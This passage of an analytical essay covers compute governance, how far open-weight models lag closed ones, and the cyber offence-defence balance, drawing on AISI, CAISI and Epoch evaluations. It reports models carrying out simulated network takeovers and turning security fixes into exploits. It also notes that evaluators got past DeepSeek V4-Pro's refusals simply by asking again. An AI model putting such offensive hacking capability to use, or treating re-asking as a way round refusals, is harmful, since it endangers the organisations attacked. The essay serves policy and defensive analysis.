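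The table shows when the developer can start a year-long training run, so the finished model arrives a year later. The developer can usually finish sooner by starting later, with better methods, and training for less time. The total wait is shortest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln *g* years, which is eleven months at *g* = 3 and three months at *g* = 60. With a hundred cards and a run of that length, the model is ready after 6.6 years at *g* = 3, 3.5 years at *g* = 10 and 2.1 years at *g* = 60.

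The formula leaves out many factors, some of which would shorten the wait. A developer who replaced the cards with better ones for the same money would also gain 1.3-fold a year from hardware. This would cut the wait in the table from 5.6 years to 4.5 at *g* = 3 but make little difference at *g* = 60. The developer would not need to train a model at all if someone published the weights of one with the capability.

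The formula has other omissions that would lengthen the time. It assumes that the developer learns every new method as soon as it exists, has equally good data, makes no failed attempts and can get a hundred cards to work together efficiently. Companies increasingly keep their methods to themselves, so a small developer may be using techniques a year or two old.

*g* also cannot stay at 60 for long. After five years at that rate, one gaming card could complete what is now a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in half an hour. The price of running models suggests that progress on any one capability slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suspect that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, which would steepen the early fall in price but not affect training compute. But if training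 compute follows even a weaker version of this pattern, later tenfold reductions will take longer than the first. Li's tests suggest that the compute needed for capabilities that depend on obscure facts may stop falling sooner.

Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a government that prohibits training above a compute threshold has to keep lowering the threshold as methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. In three years, the threshold would have to be below 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at *g* = 3, which would still take one gaming card about 1,700 years. At *g* = 60, it would have to be below 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the same card could perform in two and a half months.

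### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

The waiting-time formula applies to a fixed capability, but the leading companies keep advancing. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers will still end up close behind them, because adding compute improves models less and less.

In their model, a "meek" developer spends $1,000 on each new model, while the leader starts with the same budget and raises it 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit equally from better algorithms (*g* = 2.8) and cheaper hardware (a factor *h* = 1.4). Performance follows a published scaling law,

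*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *L* is the average error in predicting the next token and *C* is training compute. No amount of compute brings the error below 1.7.

At the start, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP and both developers are 0.85 above that floor. The leader then pulls ahead, and the gap is widest at

*t* = ln[ln(*ghs*) ÷ ln(*gh*)] ÷ (0.155 × ln *s*) ≈ 3.3 years,

where *s* is the growth in the leader's spending. The gap is then about 0.20. After ten years it has shrunk to 0.09, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. An older scaling law, in which error falls more slowly with compute, puts the widest point at about ten years.

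The result depends on measuring the gap in ability by the difference in error. After ten years in this model, the small developer's error is 0.10 above the floor and the leader's is 0.014 above it. The difference is small, but the small developer is about seven times as far from the floor as the leader, and that ratio keeps growing. If ability depends on how rarely an AI system makes mistakes, as it does in long tasks, the leader's advantage is growing.

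Researchers who estimate *g* often assume instead that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On that assumption, the gap widens as long as the leader's budget grows faster. Recent data fit this assumption better than they fit flattening returns. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

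Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson tested their prediction on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. The best model priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens was rapidly catching up with the best model at any price, which is convergence in what people can run. When they instead used parameter counts as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

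They also limit the claim to models that learn from a fixed body of human text, from which they can learn only a limited amount. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for training on data written by other models, two methods that now account for much of the progress. They make another exception for contests between opponents, such as computer security, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

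If small budgets converge on large ones, that supports the third premise but undermines the fourth, since the owners of data centres would lose the lead they are supposed to use for defence. The paper describes a "governance window" in which large organisations are well ahead and can learn to make powerful models safe before everyone has them. In the paper's model, the window eventually closes however much these organisations spend.

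### Whether limits on compute would slow the methods

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so chip controls might reduce *g* as well as *A*. To examine this, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers had needed for each.

Many of the innovations had needed very little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. One RTX 5090 could repeat them in about a week. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these needed many chips at once, but only briefly.

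Barnett then found that a strict cap on each project, set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 or at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that caps would have to be very tight to slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

The count treats every innovation as equally important, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a couple of them produced most of the gain. This hardly helps the case for caps, since the Transformer would have fallen within both limits. A more serious weakness is that published papers report the experiments that worked, while researchers also spend compute on ideas that fail and on checking that what works in a small model still works in a large one. The sample also leaves out closed models and post-training. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would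 waste less compute and look harder for methods that need little of it.

Caps may have more effect in future. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical project in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, more than a small laboratory is likely to have. Large companies would then make most of the discoveries, and *g* for everyone else would depend on what those companies publish.

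### AI systems that speed up the research

AI systems now do part of AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

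If capability improves twice as fast, *g* can much more than double. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, its yearly gain depends on *g* multiplied by the growth in training compute, and doubling the pace means squaring that product. Suppose that *g* was 3 and Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year, in line with its spending. Doubling the pace would then raise the product from 12 to 144. If compute still grows fourfold a year, *g* has risen to 36. If *g* had started at 10, it would have risen to 400.

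These numbers are probably too high. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to train for, because a program can check the answers, so progress on them may be faster than progress in general. Anthropic may also have increased its training compute faster than before. But the calculation shows that even a modest acceleration in capabilities could mean a large change in *g*. Ho's and Scher's estimates both predate METR's finding.

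However, the *g* that has risen is Anthropic's own, and a developer with a hundred gaming cards benefits only when the methods get out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Some of the new methods may also need more compute than a small developer has. So the immediate effect is probably to lengthen the lead of companies with large data centres. Small developers would catch up later, by training on the resulting models' answers or by using their own AI systems to help rediscover the methods.

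## How long new capabilities take to become freely available

A small developer with a hundred gaming cards would need years to train a model as good as today's best. In practice, people get a comparable model within months because a company publishes its weights. The third and fourth premises both depend on how many months this takes, because defenders can use their lead only until then.

### From cheaper capabilities to a preparation window

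In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the performance effect brings the biggest spender to each new capability first, and the access effect lets smaller developers follow as the cost falls. The estimates in the previous section give a rough idea of the delays. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a capability tenfold a year and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year. The cost of the capability then falls 13-fold a year, and a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches it

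ln 100 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years

after the leader. If the leader's budget also grows fourfold a year while the follower's stays the same, each year's new capabilities take ln 4 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.54 years, or six and a half months, longer to reach the follower than those of the year before.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time defenders have to prepare. It is usually shorter than the lag, because defenders can't start until somebody has noticed the capability. Developers may overlook some of what their models can do, and users, including malicious ones, may find it first. The critical period is longest against individuals, who have to wait for a cheap or free model, and shorter against a hostile state that trains its own models close to the frontier and doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish weights.

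In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called a similar interval an "adaptation buffer". Her buffer starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

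Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can watch the few largest training runs. If it is worried about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more and more developers as the capability gets cheaper. Toner therefore doubts that governments can withhold such a capability for long. But developers can lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare, by delaying wide release somewhat, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. Sometimes there may be almost no buffer, for example if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking.

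### Measuring the lag in general ability

Researchers measure how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same test and finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If it had scored two points lower, which is within the margin of error on its score, the comparison would have been with GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months.

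Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But four months is at the low end of what the index supports. Epoch AI also gives the 2026 gap as 8 points on the index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. It compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

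The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag, of six months, in its own tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

These lags are much shorter than the 1.8 years calculated above, partly because the companies that publish weights are not small. They also get more out of their compute than the calculation assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, this would have taken over a year.

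The lag is longer for models that fit on a single gaming card. Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 12 months in August 2025 and has apparently not repeated the measurement, but its index can be used for a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which take 17.5 GB at 4 bits each and fit on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on the index, slightly more than the 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of March 2025. That makes the lag about 11 months, near the top of the earlier range. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and rounding the weights to 4 bits would probably reduce its accuracy slightly.

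### The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability

General ability is only a rough guide to when a particular danger will spread. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models.

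The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a website, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 suit a specialist with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a specialist with three to ten years, and eight require more than ten years. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

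At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) uses the same results to place DeepSeek V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would mean a lag of five to eight and a half months. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with the developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

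The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and to take it over an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

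On this test, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best models by more than seven months. AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time.

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts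 with the open-weight models, which partly compensates for their lower success rates.

Safeguards made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this simply by asking again.

AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. The results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI probably slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it didn't make the special effort that a determined attacker would make to get the best out of them.

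### Later results for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running its own code on the target. The best models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

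Open-weight models had improved considerably by the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi K3's successor with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, four to five months after the Anthropic model came out.

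Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, an open-weight model could clearly carry out attacks that only closed models could manage a few months earlier. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

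### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used this index and found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The table compares this with the other measurements.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
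|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | general, on one gaming card | various | 6–12 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | various | 4 |
| CAISI | 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI | December 2026 | attacks on networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 |

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability according to Epoch AI's figures, but the reverse is true in CAISI's. The disagreement is unsurprising because the two organisations use different tests, and changing a model's score by a couple of points can change the lag by months.

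Even tests of closely related skills can give different estimates of the lag. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that test there was no lag. But GLM-5.3 scored lower than both on ExploitBench. An attacker needs to exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them, so CyberGym alone underestimates the lag.

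Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Such tuning, along with leaked questions, is the most likely reason for the difference. The analysis divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each step. This gave about 110 measurements.

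The private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. But the lag in real work may well be even longer than on the private benchmarks, because the big closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

The same analysis found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank over roughly the same period. Both findings could be right, since they cover different abilities, but there is no clear general trend.

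The lag also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Three months later, Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. The lag was therefore about three months for someone who can keep trying until an attack works, and longer for someone who needs it to work the first time.

Most of these figures describe the best open-weight model of any size, and the best ones don't fit on consumer hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 47 gaming cards. Many of its users will therefore rent it from a hosting company, whose data centre is governable compute. The host could watch for attacks and cut a customer off, which Moonshot can no longer do. An attacker who wants to avoid this oversight has to buy the 47 cards or wait for a smaller model.

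If hacking ability takes 11 months to reach a single gaming card, as general ability did in the rough estimate above, such a card could run a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 in about May 2027. It may well take longer, because small models are weakest on long tasks, and attacking a network is a very long one.

### Whether the lag holds after a jump

Measurements of the lag between closed and open-weight models cover only the capability levels that open-weight models have already reached. They therefore exclude the newest closed models, and defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match those.

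Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

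In July, AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce these jumps. The results for Kimi K3 that month suggested they might struggle to. But the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public by November, and in December AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

The capabilities of open-weight models can also jump between releases. On one hacking test, Kimi K3 scored 33% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% three months later, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 90.5% with that material included. Developers of open-weight models can therefore choose to lengthen the lag before a capability becomes freely available, but Moonshot's precaution removed only a small part of the gain.

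One jump is not much evidence. Others could copy the next one more slowly if it came from a secret method or from far more compute than they have. If closed models improve faster than open-weight ones for a sustained period, the lag grows each month by

1 − (pace of open-weight models ÷ pace of closed models)

months. If closed models improved twice as fast, for instance, the lag would grow by half a month every month, or six months a year. Anthropic's recent acceleration might have this effect, but the December results show no sign of it yet.

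Faster progress makes the defenders' job harder even if the lag stays the same. The best closed models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about 6 points in five months. At twice that pace they would gain about 12, so defenders would have to prepare for twice as much new capability in the same time.

### Models that nobody outside can use

All these measurements start from the closed model's release, but the developer has the capability earlier. Suppose a company's internal model acquires a dangerous capability in January. The company gives defenders access in April and releases the model in June, and an open-weight model matches it in November. Researchers would measure a lag of five months, but the true lag is ten months, and defenders have seven months to prepare.

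If the company told nobody until June, the window for everyone else would be only five months. Keeping a model private therefore lengthens the window only if the company lets defenders use it, warns them what is coming or uses it to protect them. AISI says Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so the lag behind Anthropic's best was longer than AISI measured.

Delaying a release also carries a risk. Pilz and colleagues note that states, competitors or terrorist groups might steal a model's weights. If they stole an unreleased model, they could have the capability before most defenders knew it existed.

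Developers of open-weight models can give others time to prepare by announcing a model before they publish its weights. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. After the weights became public, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Moonshot left less time with Kimi K3, which it released through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. CAISI published the joint assessment on 23 July, which gave anyone who relied on it four days to prepare.

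## Whether more compute favours the defender

The months before a new capability becomes freely available are useful only if defenders can protect themselves in that time. The argument's fifth premise is that they can, because the owners of large data centres have stronger AI systems than the attackers. How much a stronger system helps depends on the kind of attack. If a company finds and removes a flaw in its own software before attackers find it, no attacker can use it, however good their model is. A better model helps much less against an infection that is already spreading.

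### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Political scientists developed the idea of an offence–defence balance to describe wars between states, and some treated it as a fixed ratio. If a state needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can depend on how much both sides spend. If a country can afford to wall only half its border, the wall does little good because an invader will go round it. If both sides' budgets double, the wall covers the whole border, and the defence becomes much more than twice as effective.

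Their main example from computing is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to end up with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

zero-days, as long as neither *A* nor *D* is greater than *N*. The attacker finds *A* flaws, and (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* is the share that the defender has missed.

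If an attacker and a defender make equal efforts and each find one of a program's ten flaws, the attacker ends up with 0.9 zero-days on average, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. The attacker's average peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five flaws and falls to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, since equal growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

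Better AI models raise both sides' effort, which moves the contest along this curve. The formula leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. If programmers add flaws faster than the defender finds them, the defender never reaches the end of the curve. But two sides that use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

As both sides' resources grow, the defender wins in the end only if it can cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile and the two sides fire equal numbers, one missile in ten gets through on average. Ten missiles would then produce one hit and a thousand would produce a hundred, so equal growth favours the attacker at every scale.

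Sastry and colleagues assume that the defender has more compute, so their argument doesn't depend on equal growth favouring the defender. A lead helps in both examples. A software company that can put in *k* times the attacker's effort cuts the peak from 2.5 zero-days to 2.5 ÷ *k*. With two interceptors for each missile, only ten of the thousand missiles get through.

However, the defender's lead shrinks when it has to divide its compute among many targets. By the estimate given earlier, 20,000 H100s can generate about 100,000 times as much text as one gaming card. If they had to protect a million organisations separately, each would get the equivalent of a tenth of a gaming card, while an attacker could use a whole card against any one of them. A software company avoids this problem because it repairs a flaw once and sends the repair to every customer.

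*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed offence-defence balance and that their effect depends largely on strategy and geopolitics. History is not much help in judging the balance either. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in war don't measure it, so the lack of a clear long-run trend in death rates doesn't show that new weapons rarely change it. Nuclear missiles, for example, are very hard to stop, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

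### Many attacks against many layers

An attacker with plenty of compute can run many copies of a model at once. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) examines whether defences could withstand the resulting number of attacks. Programs that spread by themselves already attack enormous numbers of computers. They all try the same thing, so against any one target they typically all succeed or all fail, whereas AI systems could make every attempt different.

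Suppose a target has *n* layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and software that looks for unusual activity, and an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, a single attack succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of *N* attacks succeeds is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

If each layer of defence fails half the time, about one attack in a million gets through 20 layers, so a million attacks have a 61% chance of causing at least one breach. With 30 layers, the chance is only 0.09%. Each extra layer halves an attack's chance of success, so one more layer offsets a doubling in the number of attacks, and ten more offset a thousandfold increase. A chip control that cut an attacker's attempts to a thousandth would therefore help about as much as adding ten such layers.

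Improving attacks is more dangerous than increasing their number. If a stronger model raises the failure rate of each defensive layer from 50% to 60%, the risk that at least one attack gets through all 30 layers rises from 0.09% to 20%.

| Layers | How often each fails | Chance of a breach in a million attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 61% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 30 | 60% | 20% |
| 30, of which 11 fail together | 50% | 61% |

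The last row shows what happens when layers are not independent. If 11 layers run on the same operating system and a single flaw defeats them all, they count as one layer, which leaves the target with the equivalent of 20. An attacker can also sometimes bypass every layer, for instance with an administrator's stolen password. If one attack in a million succeeds this way, a million attacks have at least a 63% chance of causing a breach, however many layers there are. Lohn does not model such failures, so the results for large numbers of layers are probably too optimistic.

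Layers can be useful even if intruders can overcome every one, because each layer gives defenders more time to catch them. Let *λ* be the rate at which defenders detect intruders and *τ* the time an intruder needs to overcome a layer. An attack then gets through *n* layers unnoticed with probability *e*^(−*λτn*). If *λτ* is 1, a million attacks on 20 layers have a 0.2% chance of causing at least one breach. If attackers become twice as fast and detection does not improve, *λτ* falls to 0.5 and a breach is practically certain. The defender would need 40 layers to bring the risk back to 0.2%.

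If both sides speed up equally, *λτ* stays the same, although faster attackers can make more attempts. Lohn finds it hard to say which side AI will speed up more. Attackers already scan networks automatically, and they can't copy stolen files faster than the connection allows. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

Attackers who learn from their failures are a greater threat. If they have to beat each layer only once, they get through *n* layers after about *n*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* failed attempts, where *p* is the chance of beating a layer on each try. For 20 layers that each fail half the time, that is about 20 failures, whereas attackers who don't learn would need around a million attempts. Safety then depends on noticing the attempts and repairing the layers. Lohn gives an example with 15 harder layers, each of which takes about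 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. Against 100,000 separate attackers, the risk that at least one gets through is just under 5%. Doubling the chance of detection cuts that risk to about one in 100 million.

However, an attacker can often practise without being detected. Anyone who can get a copy of the target's firewall or operating system can have a model try thousands of failed attacks on it in private, and the target may see only the attempt that works.

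### Well-maintained software

The best evidence that stronger AI helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with 267 Chinese companies, which could not use the model. Relative to the Chinese companies, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many serious ones. Their own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per organisation to 32. The organisations took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

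Before the organisations had access, 1.4% of the flaws they disclosed were exploited within a month. That share then fell by about two thirds, but only because the organisations disclosed many more flaws that nobody attacked. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so Mosk doesn't conclude that the organisations prevented any attacks. With only about 6.5 exploited flaws a month, the data could hide a moderate change in either direction.

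This is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula predicts for defenders who have found only a small share of the flaws, since they will have missed most of those attackers know about. By June 2026, disclosures were more than four times their 2025 average, so the organisations were evidently not running out of flaws to find. It may also be too soon to see an effect. Mosk points out that attackers had largely prepared that summer's zero-day attacks before the project began.

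Mosk's data end on 28 October, a week before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The data show what defenders can do while they have a better model than attackers, but not what happens once attackers have a comparable one.

Repair may become the bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet disclosed, whereas Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Defenders also have to deal with false reports. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible report of a nonexistent flaw in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to reject it. Attackers can also disguise new flaws as repairs, and research cited in that paper estimates that this costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it.

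### Old systems and small organisations

A security update protects only the people who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most discussions of the balance between attackers and defenders assume a defender like Google, while many companies are "trailing-edge organizations" with old software and too few security staff. Only 32% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% use two-factor authentication.

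Delayed or missed repairs can have severe consequences. In 2017 the WannaCry program locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw it used. In the same year, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit agency. Equifax had installed the repair on most of its systems but missed one old web application. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic repairs and a complete inventory, but the company had not carried them out in time.

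Murphy and Stone think that most such organisations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce. An attack is worthwhile only if the expected takings exceed the cost, and the takings from a small company may not cover weeks of an expert's time. AI lowers that cost. Real attacks will cost more than the $42 it took with Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks, but at anything near that price almost any company would be worth attacking.

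AI also gives these organisations less time to install repairs, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was and AI can help them exploit it sooner. Murphy and Stone describe a security researcher who had GPT-4 analyse a repair and write a working attack. So when large software companies repair twice as many flaws, customers who install updates late are exposed to twice as many attacks of this kind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that well-resourced defenders may gain while trailing organisations and states fall further behind.

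Murphy and Stone expect AI to help defenders considerably in the long run. It can check code before release, watch network traffic and keep an inventory of every machine, which would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But each organisation has to fit such tools to its own systems, and the organisations that most need them have the fewest staff to do that work.

The dangers are greatest in critical infrastructure, where *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favours the attacker. Power and water companies may be unable to stop their systems for repairs, or may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. An attack on a power grid can also burn out transformers, which may take years to replace. The paper contrasts these systems with Google's Chrome browser, which is more resilient because it receives frequent updates.

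A power company that can't repair an old controller can still disconnect it from the internet or limit what it can do. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn lists control over their own networks as one of nine advantages for defenders. Defenders can also watch those networks, and they outnumber attackers. But Lohn lists nine advantages for attackers too, such as the freedom to choose when and whom to strike, and concludes that the subject is "too multifaceted for a single answer".

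The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also leaves the question open. It describes the balance as "critical but dynamic", and Bengio and colleagues expect it to depend partly on who gets access to models and which research gets funding. The report also mentions that defenders are at a disadvantage because a hospital or power company needs security tools it can rely on, while an attacker can use a tool that works only occasionally. The report appeared in February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Mosk's results have since strengthened the case for defence in well-maintained software, but they provide little evidence about a water company with a twenty-year-old control system.

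### Biology

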